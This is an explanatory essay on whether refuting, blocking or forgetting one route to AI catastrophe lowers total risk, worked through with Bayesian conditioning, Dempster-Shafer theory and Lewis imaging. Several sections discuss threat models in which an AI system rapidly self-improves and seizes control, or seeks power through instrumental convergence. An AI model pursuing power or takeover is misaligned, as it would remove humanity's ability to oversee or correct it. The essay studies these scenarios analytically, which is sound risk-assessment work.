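# Does ruling out one route to AI catastrophe lower the total risk?

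## What it means to remove a route to AI catastrophe

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually consider more than one kind of disaster. Some fear that one very capable system will seize control within days or weeks. Others expect people to gradually hand decisions over to machines until they can no longer take them back, or expect a terrorist group to build a biological weapon with an AI model's help. An estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe has to combine these scenarios, and the set changes over time as researchers refute some, safeguards prevent others, and people lose interest in a few.

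A person whose main fear is a sudden takeover by one AI system might become convinced that no such takeover will happen. She might then worry less about AI, since one of the ways it could end badly is gone. Or she might reason that powerful AI was always going to go wrong somehow, and shift her fear to the remaining scenarios. These reactions are partly compatible, because each remaining scenario can become more probable while the overall probability of catastrophe falls. Conditioning, the standard rule for updating on evidence, normally has both effects. But the rule covers only evidence, and a person can stop believing in a takeover, or stop thinking about one, without any evidence against it.

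### Catastrophe, route and total risk

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines existential catastrophe more narrowly, as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. An engineered virus that killed five million people would count under Chin's definition, but not under Kasirzadeh's if the world recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential catastrophes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent loss of human influence over the future, and note that these can overlap. Any of these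 definitions can be used to reason about routes, as long as it stays the same from one estimate to the next. Otherwise, an estimate could fall just because permanent loss of influence no longer counts as a catastrophe, even though nothing new has been learned about AI.

A route is one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Chin draws several as flowcharts that run from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the biological case, developers release an AI tool for biological design, a malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen, and people die.

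Kasirzadeh separates four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. If risks are causes, removing one from a list leaves one fewer risk. But total risk is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens by any route, listed or not, and removing a route from the list does not guarantee that this probability falls.

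A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) uses the example of a friend, Jan, who might be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If Jan must be exactly one of these, the three possibilities form a partition, a list in which exactly one entry is true, and the credences in them sum to 1.

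Routes to AI catastrophe can overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki give the examples of competitive pressure weakening safeguards and a catastrophe speeding up a loss of human influence. When two routes can both occur, the probability that at least one does is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so simply adding P(A) and P(B) double-counts the futures in which both occur. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort cases of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by intent. Their categories are, in order, killing that nobody intended, then killing intended by states, by institutions, by individuals and by AI itself. To deal with overlap, they put a case that fits several categories into the earliest one.

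Lists of routes are also incomplete. Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that their categories, which cover every possible omnicide, leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, in which humanity dies out without anyone killing it.

The usual way to deal with an incomplete list is to add a catch-all, an entry for every possibility not listed by name. The statistician G.A. Barnard called this a "something else" hypothesis in remarks posted in 2014 as *The Bayesian "catch-all" factor*. He considered it workable if one can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. That condition is hard to meet for AI, since many of the systems in question do not exist yet and Chin, for one, presents a list of six risks as illustrative only. Ruhmkorff (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, treats the catch-all in science as the hypothesis that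 all available theories are false, and points out that such a hypothesis makes no definite predictions. For example, if the earth's rotation does not completely explain the sun's apparent motion, astronomers would observe stellar parallax, a shift in the apparent positions of stars, under some of the alternative explanations but not others. Similarly, an observation can count heavily against a named route to AI catastrophe, but it is hard to say what would count against "some other route" as such.

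### An example with numbers

Suppose that the person who fears a takeover starts with the following credences, all for the same period of time.

| Label | Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sudden takeover by one AI system | 0.15 |
| B | Gradual loss of human control | 0.15 |
| C | Deliberate misuse of AI by people | 0.10 |
| U | Catastrophe by an unlisted route | 0.10 |
| S | No AI catastrophe | 0.50 |

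Her total risk is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50. These numbers are invented for illustration. Chin describes the routes in far more detail, as do Sienicki and Sienicki, but they assign no probabilities to them.

Sudden takeover (A) corresponds to what Chin calls sudden loss of control, in which an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent, for instance by improving itself, and carries out plans that end in catastrophe. Gradual loss of control (B) can happen without any one actor causing it. In the version Chin describes, AI displaces human labour until people can no longer pay for basic necessities and lose their autonomy. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" version, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Deliberate misuse (C) includes biological attacks and cyberattacks.

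The unlisted routes (U) include some that specialists know but this short table omits, such as a war that grows out of an international race to develop AI, and others that nobody has thought of. A person who added up only A, B and C would get 0.40 and would be treating every unlisted route as impossible. The last entry, S, also covers a range of outcomes, from futures where AI goes very well to futures with serious accidents that fall short of catastrophe.

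Only the first route to be completed counts, so the four routes are mutually exclusive by definition. Critch and Tsimerman instead settle overlaps by the order of their categories. If an AI system seizes control five years before a terrorist group would have released a pathogen, the whole probability of that future counts toward A. The 0.10 for misuse is therefore the probability that misuse causes a catastrophe first, which may be well below the probability that it would eventually have done so. This distinction doesn't affect the sum, but it matters if somebody prevents the takeover, because the terrorist group could still release the pathogen.

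### Refuting, blocking, withdrawing, forgetting

"Eliminating" a route can mean at least four things, and they differ in what has changed.

Refuting a route means learning that the catastrophe will not happen that way. For example, researchers might establish that an AI system's gains from improving itself shrink so quickly that no system can pull far ahead of its rivals, which would rule out A. This would change what people know about the world but not the world itself. Ruhmkorff notes that eliminating scientific theories is not usually all-or-nothing. Similarly, evidence that "refutes" a route to AI catastrophe usually makes it much less likely but seldom reduces its probability to zero.

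Blocking a route means changing the world so that the catastrophe can no longer happen that way. For example, developers might close the biological branch of C by stripping biological design tools of the capabilities an attacker would need. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential transition can reduce the risk of a pathway, but that alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities must be examined before anyone makes claims about overall risk. If attackers can get the same help from another tool, the transition was not essential, and the measure may have slowed them down without blocking the route.

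Withdrawing an argument for a route removes a reason to believe in it but doesn't provide evidence against it. A philosopher might fear an AI takeover because of a supposed proof that capable AI systems seek power, then find a mistake in the proof. She now has less reason to expect a takeover, but still no evidence against one. Outsiders can easily confuse this with refuting the route, because in both cases critics of the scenario have won a debate.

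A route can also drop out of consideration, a change called awareness contraction. A government office might adopt a new risk register that omits gradual loss of control, and after some years of staff turnover nobody there thinks of B any more. Pettigrew uses the example of Jan's politics to distinguish learning evidence from a change in awareness. Learning that Jan is not a conservative is evidence, and a person can update on it. Acquiring the concept "leftist" for the first time instead adds a possibility to which the person had never assigned any credence. Awareness contraction removes such a possibility. The office may well report a lower total risk afterwards, although B is as likely as before.

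Deliberately leaving a route out is not yet contraction. Critch and Tsimerman name the extinction scenario they omit, and apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. But a reader who adopts their five categories and forgets the caveat is in much the same position as the office.

One episode can mix several of these changes. For example, critics might find a flaw in a well-known argument for sudden takeover, and interest might fade until, ten years later, new researchers have barely heard of the scenario, even though nobody has refuted the route or blocked it.

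### Routes, premises and arguments

It also matters whether we have removed a route, a premise or an argument. A route is a way for the catastrophe to happen. A premise is a claim about the world that several routes share, and an argument is a reason to believe in a route or a premise. Debates about AI often confuse the three, for example when they discuss sudden takeover.

Chin traces the concern about takeover mainly to two ideas, both of which Kasirzadeh also sets out. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have benevolent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as preserving oneself and acquiring resources. Together they support an argument that a superintelligent system would tend to seek power whatever its original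 goal.

Neither thesis describes a takeover. Chin observes that arguments of this kind typically present catastrophe as the default outcome once superintelligence exists, without spelling out the physical steps. To draw a flowchart, Chin has to borrow from a work of fiction in which the AI system creates bioweapons and builds drones. Showing that the drones could not work would refute that story, but it would not rule out the route, since the system might use other means. It would not refute the argument either, which never depended on drones. Refuting the argument could also leave the route open. If instrumental convergence turned out to be unfounded, an AI system might still seize power because somebody had trained it to.

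Evidence against a shared premise can lower the risk from several routes at once. Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control both assume AI systems that can do much of the work through which people now run their societies. Misuse requires less, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Strong evidence that AI progress will stop well short of that level would therefore make both takeover and gradual loss of control less likely, while the risk from misuse might change little. Evidence that no single system can pull ahead of its rivals counts mainly against sudden takeover. Published estimates of AI risk differ partly because some treat catastrophe as the result of any one of many separate routes, and others as the result of a chain of conditions that must all hold.

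Someone who no longer fears an AI takeover (A) has to ask what persuaded her. If it was a limit on self-improvement, her evidence concerns A, and she can calculate how the probabilities of the other routes should change. If it was a general slowdown in AI, her evidence also bears on B, and she would be wrong to simply transfer her fear from A to B.

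## When a route is shown to be false: the probability calculation

Suppose a limit on self-improvement has persuaded her that A will not happen, and that she has learned nothing else. Conditioning then determines how she should update her other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into three steps. First, she sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero. Next, she multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Last, she recalculates her credence in any broader claim, such as "there will be an AI catastrophe", by adding up her credences in the possibilities where the claim is true.

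With A gone, the other credences sum to 0.85. She divides each of them by 0.85, which raises it by about 18%.

| Possibility | Before | After learning "not A" |
|---|---|---|
| A: sudden takeover | 0.15 | 0 |
| B: gradual loss of control | 0.15 | 0.176 |
| C: deliberate misuse | 0.10 | 0.118 |
| U: unlisted route | 0.10 | 0.118 |
| S: no AI catastrophe | 0.50 | 0.588 |
| Total risk (A + B + C + U) | 0.50 | 0.412 |

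Her total risk falls by almost nine percentage points, although every remaining route has become more likely. This is because she redistributes A's probability among all the outcomes compatible with "not A", including S, the future without catastrophe.

The probabilities of B, C and S are all multiplied by the same factor because "not A" is true under each of them, so this evidence alone gives her no reason to favour one over another. She thought gradual loss of control was one and a half times as likely as misuse before, and she should still think so afterwards.

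### A formula for the new total

Let D stand for an AI catastrophe by any route. Every takeover of type A is a catastrophe, so the catastrophes that do not involve A have probability P(D) − P(A). Conditioning divides this by the probability of "not A", which is 1 − P(A):

P(D | not A) = (P(D) − P(A)) / (1 − P(A))

The vertical bar means "given that". In the example, the formula gives 0.35 / 0.85, or 0.412. The formula holds whenever A lies wholly inside D, even if the routes are not mutually exclusive.

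To find how far the total falls, subtract the new total from the old one. Over the common denominator 1 − P(A), the numerator is P(D)(1 − P(A)) − P(D) + P(A), and most of this cancels:

Fall in total risk = P(A)(1 − P(D)) / (1 − P(A))

None of these factors can be negative, so learning only that a route is false never raises the total risk. It leaves the total unchanged only if she already gave A zero probability or was already certain of catastrophe.

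Ruling out A frees its probability of 0.15, and part of that goes to the other routes. Their combined probability rises from 0.35 to 0.412, a gain of 0.062, which is 41% of 0.15. This percentage equals the new total risk because conditioning divides the freed probability among the remaining outcomes in proportion to their size, and catastrophes make up 41% of the remaining probability. The other 59% of the freed probability goes to outcomes without a catastrophe.

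How much a refutation matters therefore depends heavily on a person's initial probabilities. The next table compares three people who all assign a probability of 0.15 to a sudden takeover.

| Total before | Total after | Fall | Share of A's 0.15 that goes to other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.059 | 14.1 points | 5.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.412 | 8.8 points | 41% |
| 0.95 | 0.941 | 0.9 points | 94% |

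The pessimist at 0.95 drops by less than one point, although he has followed the same rule as the other two. His credence in S grew by 18%, as theirs did, but 18% of 0.05 is very little. The change is easier to see in odds. He thought catastrophe was 19 times as likely as safety and now thinks it is 16 times as likely. A small change in someone's overall probability of catastrophe is therefore poor evidence that he ignored the refutation, or that he had decided on doom in advance and is looking for a new reason. It is fair, though, to ask him what supports the 0.80 he assigned to catastrophe by other routes.

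The formula also applies to successive refutations. If the first person, who began at 0.50, later learns that gradual loss of control will not happen either, her total falls to 0.20 / 0.70, or 0.286. Ruling out misuse as well lowers it to 0.10 / 0.60, or 0.167. The remaining risk is all in the catch-all U, whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.167 although nobody has learned anything specifically about unlisted routes. Barnard allows a catch-all only if one can honestly think it improbable, and that condition becomes harder to meet with each named route that researchers rule out.

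### The case against moving all of the fear

Her original credences imply that the probability of catastrophe without A is 0.35 out of 0.85, or about 0.41. She might still feel that A's whole 0.15 should go to B, C and U, because she continues to think that AI has an even chance of ending badly. But if she plans to say 0.50 when she learns "not A", her plan conflicts with her original credences, and a bookmaker who knows about it can offer her bets that she would accept but that together guarantee her a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lewis and Teller for arguments of this type.

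On her original credences, $41.18 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens, but is called off and refunded if A happens. The bookmaker buys this bet from her. He also sells her, for $7.50, a bet that pays $8.82 if A does not happen, which is fair at a credence of 0.85. If A happens, she refunds the first bet and loses the $7.50 she paid for the second. If she learns instead that A will not happen, she still puts catastrophe at 0.50 and will pay the bookmaker $50 for a new $100 bet on it. The two $100 bets then cancel out whether or not a catastrophe happens, but she paid $8.82 more for the one she bought than she received for the one she sold. She makes $1.32 on the side bet, so she again loses $7.50 overall.

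Nobody could collect such winnings after an extinction, so the bets only show an inconsistency. A common objection to such arguments is that they give a practical reason for conditioning, when the reason should be about evidence. Some philosophers instead defend conditioning by appealing to the accuracy of credences. Both kinds of argument apply only to a person who learns just "not A" and stands by her earlier credences.

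### Evidence that bears on more than one route

Evidence about AI rarely shows only that route A is false. A person calculating the total risk has to condition on everything they have learned, including why the route is closed.

Suppose alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, is either hard or easy, with a probability of 0.5 for each. There are three routes to catastrophe. A route is open if it will cause a catastrophe unless another route causes one first, so a catastrophe happens if at least one route is open. Each route is open with probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy, and the routes are independent given the difficulty of alignment.

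If alignment is hard, the chance that all three routes are closed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.999. If it is easy, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. The total risk is the average of 0.999 and 0.14, or about 0.57.

The effect of learning that the first route is closed depends on why it is closed. The reason may be related to the difficulty of alignment. Perhaps researchers tried to make systems behave well in the setting that mattered for this route, and succeeded. A closed route is then 9.5 times as likely if alignment is easy (0.95) as if it is hard (0.1), so the probability that alignment is hard drops from 0.5 to about 0.10. The reason may instead be unrelated to alignment. Perhaps the route needed a technology that physicists have shown nobody can build. This would be equally likely whether alignment was easy or hard,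 so the probability that it is hard stays at 0.5.

| | Before | Closure reflects difficulty | Closure is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that alignment is hard | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Probability that a given remaining route is open | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Total risk | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The same route closes in both versions, but the total risk falls by 39 percentage points in one version and by 3 in the version where the closure is unrelated to the other routes. In that version, the only futures that become safe are those in which the first route was the only one open, and these had a probability of 0.027.

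The formula for P(D | not A) still works here. Each route is open with probability 0.475, so the formula gives (0.571 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475), or about 0.18. That is the right answer for someone who learns that the route is closed but not why, since in this model a closed route usually indicates easy alignment. The physicists' result adds information, and conditioning on all the information gives 0.54.

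The remaining routes also behave differently from those in the first example. There, B, C and U all became more likely because the entries were mutually exclusive and A's probability had to be redistributed among those that remained. In the model with a shared cause, the two remaining routes either become much less likely or keep the same probability. So refuting one route doesn't always make the others more probable. It does if the routes are mutually exclusive, as they are when only the first catastrophe counts, and if the evidence has no further bearing on any of them.

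Evidence against one route can raise the total risk. Suppose the credences are again 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.10 for C, 0.10 for U and 0.50 for S, and a survey of large companies finds that dozens of them run equally capable AI systems, with none pulling ahead, and that managers have mostly stopped checking the decisions these systems make. Suppose also that this result would be impossible if A were true, and three times as likely if society is on course to lose control gradually (B) as it is under C, U or S. Multiplying each credence by the relative likelihood of the result gives 0 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.10 each for C and U, and 0.50 for S. These sum to 1.15, and the catastrophes account for 0.65 of that, so the total risk rises from 0.50 to 0.65 / 1.15, or about 0.57.

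She has good reason to be more worried than before, even though she has ruled out her main fear. In this example, the total would stay at 0.50 if the survey result were exactly twice as likely under B as under the other remaining hypotheses, because the rise in B would offset the loss of A. More generally, the total rises whenever the evidence was more likely, on average, given a catastrophe than given none, whether or not it also rules out a route.

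### How the elimination was learned

How someone learned that a route is false can matter as much as why it is false. The standard illustration is the Monty Hall problem. Selvin first posed it, and Marilyn vos Savant made it popular years later in a magazine column, according to *Robust Probability Updating* (2015). A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, shows her a goat, and offers to let her switch to door 2.

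The contestant should switch from door 1 to door 2. The host always opens a door with a goat and never opens hers. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and we assume he picks between them at random. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as he is if it is behind door 1. Since the doors were equally likely at the start, her own door stays at 1/3 and door 2 rises to 2/3. Simply eliminating door 3 and giving the other two doors 1/2 each would ignore how the host chose which door to open.

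*Robust Probability Updating* traces the error to "conditioning within the wrong sample space". The contestant's list of possibilities needs to include what the host would do in each case, as well as where the car is. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern give the condition under which she can ignore the host and simply cross off a door. The report she received must have been equally likely in every possibility compatible with it, which statisticians call "coarsening at random". They prove that this condition is sure to hold only when the possible reports exclude one another. An investigator who sets out to answer one yes-or-no question and publishes whichever answer she finds meets this requirement, but a host who chooses which goat to show does not.

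Refutations of AI scenarios can come from either kind of source. Suppose an institute knows how the future will turn out and has promised to rule out one route, but can choose only between gradual loss of control (B) and misuse (C). If one of these will cause a catastrophe, the institute rules out the other. If neither will, it tosses a coin to decide which to rule out. It announces that misuse will not cause a catastrophe. Crossing off C appears to lower the total risk to 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.444.

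The institute's clearing of C is slightly bad news, because it raises the total risk from 0.50 to 0.524. If B is true, the institute was certain to clear C, whereas under A, U or S there was only an even chance that it would. B therefore keeps its credence of 0.15, while the other three are halved, to 0.075 for A, 0.05 for U and 0.25 for S. These sum to 0.525, of which catastrophes account for 0.275, giving the total risk of 0.524. The probability of B, gradual loss of control, has almost doubled, from 0.15 to 0.286, because the institute might have cleared it and did not. Had the institute cleared B instead, the total risk would have fallen to 0.474. Weighted by how likely each announcement was, the two results average exactly 0.50, because everybody knew beforehand that the institute would clear something.

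Usually nobody knows the source's habits so precisely. Fagin and Halpern (2013) work through a related puzzle in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully says "b". Let α be the probability that the jailer says "b" when a is the one who will live and the jailer could therefore name either b or c. The probability that a survives is then α / (1 + α). If the jailer picks at random between b and c, this is 1/3, the same as before a asked. But it can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, depending on the jailer's habit, which prisoner a cannot observe.

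The same uncertainty is worse in the institute's case. Let α now be the probability that it clears C when both B and C are false. If α is 1, the total after the announcement is 0.444, the same as from simply crossing off C. If α is 0.6, the announcement does not change the total. As α approaches 0, the total approaches 1, because the institute would then hardly ever clear C unless B was true.

No real institute has such foresight, but a weaker version of the problem is fairly common, because a company may publish its successes in ruling out dangers and withhold its other results. A reader who wants to condition on such a refutation needs some idea of what the company would have published if the work had gone badly. Grünwald and Halpern admit that the larger list of possibilities is often hard to write down, and that the need for it may become clear only afterwards.

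### Why a route at exactly zero cannot return

So far the probability of A has gone to exactly zero, and conditioning can never raise it again. A new credence is the old one multiplied by a factor that reflects the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Cook (2008), in *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell*, compares a musician who claims to be able to identify the composer of a piece with a drunk who claims to be able to predict coin tosses. Each is right ten times out of ten, which should make both claims more credible. But someone who began by thinking the drunk's claim impossible will go on thinking so, however many tosses the drunk gets right. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the warning against credences of zero "Cromwell's rule".

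In practice, the person in the example reads a paper that argues for a limit on self-improvement, and the paper could contain a mistake, so she can't be certain that A is false. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that a probability of 0 corresponds to infinite log odds, so reaching it from any ordinary probability would take infinitely strong evidence. Suppose the paper lowers her probability of A to 0.001 and the remaining probabilities keep their proportions. Her total is then 0.4124, compared with 0.4118 if A were exactly 0, so the difference hardly matters for now.

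The difference between a credence of 0.001 and a credence of zero matters if the result later fails. Suppose one AI system starts to improve itself rapidly, which is 200 times as likely if A is true as if it is false. Her credence in a takeover would rise from 0.001 to about 0.17. A credence of zero would stay at zero, and she could restore the route only by abandoning conditioning and choosing new credences by hand. Anyone who deletes a refuted scenario from a risk model also sets its probability to zero, whether or not they mean to.

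The same principle applies to evidence that counts against A without ruling it out. If an observation is ten times less likely under A than under each of the other possibilities, A's weight falls from 0.15 to 0.015 and the total risk becomes 0.365 / 0.865, or 0.422. A complete refutation would give 0.412, so strong evidence against A lowers the total almost as much. If the evidence changes her credence in A without giving her a definite proposition to condition on, she can use Jeffrey's rule, which generalizes conditioning to such cases.

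### Belief in a set of routes

These calculations all assume that she can divide her credence among the routes. Someone may instead believe that powerful AI will go wrong somehow, but have no opinion about whether it will happen through A, B, C or U. Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which builds on earlier work by Arthur Dempster, presents a theory that allows for this as an alternative to ordinary probabilities and conditioning.

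In Shafer's theory a person distributes a total "mass" of 1 over sets of possibilities. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, use the example of a patient with jaundice, who has either hepatitis, cirrhosis, a gallstone or pancreatic cancer. A test might support "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6 without favoring either one. The doctor then puts a mass of 0.6 on that pair. She puts the remaining 0.4 on the set of all four diseases, because the test gave her no reason to believe in the gallstone or the cancer. Evidence against hepatitis counts as evidence for the set of the other three.

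Two numbers then replace the single probability. The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it. After the test, no mass is on hepatitis alone, so the doctor's belief in hepatitis is 0, while its plausibility is 1. Her belief in "hepatitis or cirrhosis" is 0.6.

Dempster's rule eliminates a possibility by removing it from every set that contains it. Each mass stays with whatever is left of its set. If nothing is left, the rule discards the mass and scales up the others so that they sum to 1. Suppose our worrier has a specific argument for a takeover, with a mass of 0.10, and a general argument that AI will go wrong by some route, with a mass of 0.40. The other 0.50 is assigned to a future without catastrophe. Then she learns that A is false.

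| Set | Mass before | What remains of the set | Mass after |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.10 | nothing | 0 |
| {A, B, C, U} | 0.40 | {B, C, U} | 0.444 |
| {S} | 0.50 | {S} | 0.556 |

Her belief in a catastrophe began at 0.50, as in the original example, and eliminating A lowers it to 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.444. With ordinary probabilities it fell to 0.412. The result is higher here because she had not committed any of the undivided 0.40 to A, so eliminating A does not remove any of it.

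Under Dempster's rule, the 0.10 on {A} goes to no set in particular, and the rescaling raises the mass on every surviving set, including {S}. *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes* (Van Wallendael and Hastie, 1990), a psychological study of how people revise their opinions of murder suspects, describes belief in a cleared suspect as moving to the set of remaining suspects. It would be a mistake to think that the 0.10 likewise passes only to the other routes. In the version without rescaling, described in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2000), the 0.10 would stay on the empty set, as a measure of how far the new evidence conflicts with what she believed before.

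If she had no specific argument for a takeover and put the full 0.50 on {A, B, C, U}, eliminating A would leave her total belief in catastrophe at 0.50. Dempster's rule would move all of that belief to {B, C, U}. Someone who was always sure that AI would go wrong somehow reacts the same way, shifting all her fear to the remaining routes, and the rule makes that reaction seem reasonable.

It is doubtful whether ruling out one route should lower the total risk. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (Voorbraak 2013) discusses a murder case, originally from Smets, with the same structure. A crime boss tosses a fair coin to decide between a male and a female killer. Mary is the only woman available. If the coin calls for a man, the boss picks Peter or Paul, but nobody knows how he chooses. Peter turns out to have an alibi. A Bayesian who had given Peter and Paul 1/4 each now gives Paul 1/3 and Mary 2/3.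 Dempster's rule gives Paul and Mary 1/2 each, as though the alibi were no evidence about how the coin landed.

Voorbraak argues that Peter's innocence does bear on how the coin landed. If the boss would have been likely to choose Peter over Paul, Peter's innocence is evidence that the coin came down for Mary. The strength of that evidence depends on the unknown chance that he would have chosen Peter, so Paul's probability could be anything between 0 and 1/2. Fagin and Halpern defend this kind of answer, which conditions every probability assignment compatible with the information and reports the whole range. For the person with an undivided 0.50, the total risk after A is ruled out would lie between 0 (if all of the 0.50 had belonged to A) and 0.50 (if none of it had). Dempster's rule gives the top of that range.

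The same happens with the three prisoners. Dempster's rule gives prisoner a a 1/2 chance of survival, and Fagin and Halpern show that this amounts to assuming the jailer says "b" whenever he truthfully can. They call this a somewhat unnatural way to update. Smets would reply that belief functions measure justified support, and that without evidence for a random selection there is no probability to divide. This is a fair reason to leave the 0.50 undivided at first, but a weaker reason to keep all of it after A is ruled out, because some of the support may have rested on A without her noticing.

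One kind of information would justify her in keeping the total at 0.50. Voorbraak contrasts the alibi, which concerns this particular murder, with an undercover agent's report that the boss had decided to use Paul if the coin called for a man. The report also clears Peter, but it has no bearing on how the coin fell, so Paul and Mary stay at 1/2 each. Similarly, she might learn from a source with no bearing on whether AI goes wrong that, if it does, it will not be through a sudden takeover. All of A's 0.15 would then move to the other routes, and B would rise to 0.214 instead of 0.176.

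## When a route is blocked or its argument is withdrawn

Suppose governments prevent the sudden takeover by requiring developers to run their most capable models on chips with a limit that no program can override. The person in the example now knows that A will not happen, just as she did after reading about the limit on self-improvement. But she shouldn't repeat the calculation that took her from 0.50 to 0.412. Unlike a refutation, the chip limit changes what happens, and something else will happen in the futures that would have included a takeover.

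Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, points out that a complete set of probabilities determines how to respond to any observation but not how to respond to an action. For example, a low barometer reading is a reason to expect a storm, but not for somebody who has forced the needle down by hand. Conditioning on "the reading is low" treats both cases alike. Similarly, a forecaster needs only her credences in A, B, C, U and S when researchers refute A. If governments block A, she also needs to know what would have happened without it.

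### Lewis's imaging

In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, the philosopher David Lewis (1976) described a rule that uses this extra information. He called it imaging and introduced it to analyse "if" sentences. A person spreads her credence over possible worlds, each a complete way things could turn out. To image on "A does not happen", she moves all her credence in each world with a takeover to the most similar world without one. The other worlds keep the credence they had and may gain more.

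*Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) repeats an example from Lewis in which three worlds each have a probability of 1/3 and the third is then excluded. Conditioning raises the other two to 1/2 each. Imaging moves the third world's probability to the world most similar to it. If that is the second world, the first stays at 1/3 and the second rises to 2/3. Lewis considered both rules minimal changes, in different senses. Conditioning preserves the ratios among the remaining possibilities, while imaging moves no probability further than necessary.

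The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors later generalized the rule so that a world's probability can be split among several others. The next table applies the generalized rule to the running example.

| Possibility | Before | A refuted | A blocked, all to B | A blocked, 2/3 to B and 1/3 to S | A blocked, all to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden takeover | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: gradual loss of control | 0.15 | 0.176 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
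| C: deliberate misuse | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| U: unlisted route | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| S: no AI catastrophe | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Total risk | 0.50 | 0.412 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Let r be the share of A's probability that goes to other catastrophes. The total after blocking is then

P(D) − P(A)(1 − r)

Blocking the takeover lowers the total by the full 0.15 if r is 0, and not at all if r is 1, because every future it saves from A then ends in another catastrophe. Conditioning and imaging give the same total when r is 0.412, because conditioning treats the futures with a takeover as if they would turn out like all the rest without one. So blocking a route lowers her total by less than refuting it does if more than about 41% of the futures with a takeover would have ended in some other catastrophe without the takeover.

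The split depends on what would have caused the takeover. If competition would have caused it, by leading developers to deploy systems whose goals they could not control, then those systems are still in use after the limit on the chips and the companies are still competing. Society may well lose control gradually instead, so most of A's 0.15 should go to B. If the takeover would have come from a rare blunder in one laboratory, preventing it probably leaves a safe future, and most of the 0.15 should go to S. Some of it may also go to C, to account for misuse that the takeover would have prevented.

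### Similar worlds and causal mechanisms

Lewis's rule depends on a judgement about which worlds are most similar, and he left that judgement to whoever applies the rule. According to *About Updating* (2013), most criticism of imaging concerns this similarity, and Pearl complains that it is "almost unconstrained". Hajek, a philosopher who rejects accounts based on similarity, raises a problem about unspecific suppositions, and "A does not happen" is one. There might be no takeover because the limit on the chips holds, because AI progress has stalled, or because a war has destroyed the data centres, and these futures carry very different risks. Hajek would replace similarity with conditional chances, which here means asking how likely another catastrophe would be, given that A does not happen.

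Pearl solves this by specifying the causes. In his models, each variable depends on its direct causes and a random disturbance, through a function he calls a mechanism. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. He writes the result as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets a variable to x, to distinguish it from P(y | x), the probability of y when somebody observes x.

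Huber proves in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that, in causal models without loops, an intervention gives the same probabilities as Lewis's imaging. Each combination of background conditions keeps its probability, and that probability goes to the future those conditions would produce once the mechanism has changed. The most similar world is therefore the one with the same background conditions.

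In the three-route model from the previous section, the difficulty of alignment affects every route. Learning that the first route was closed, but not why, lowered the total risk from 0.57 to 0.18, mainly because a closed route suggests that alignment is easy. If engineers instead close the route regardless of how hard alignment is, the total falls only to 0.54, because alignment is as likely to be hard as before and the other two routes are unaffected. Another route was also open in 94% of the futures in which the first was open, so r is 0.94 here. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that intervening and conditioning can differ when two variables share a cause, although the result is much older.

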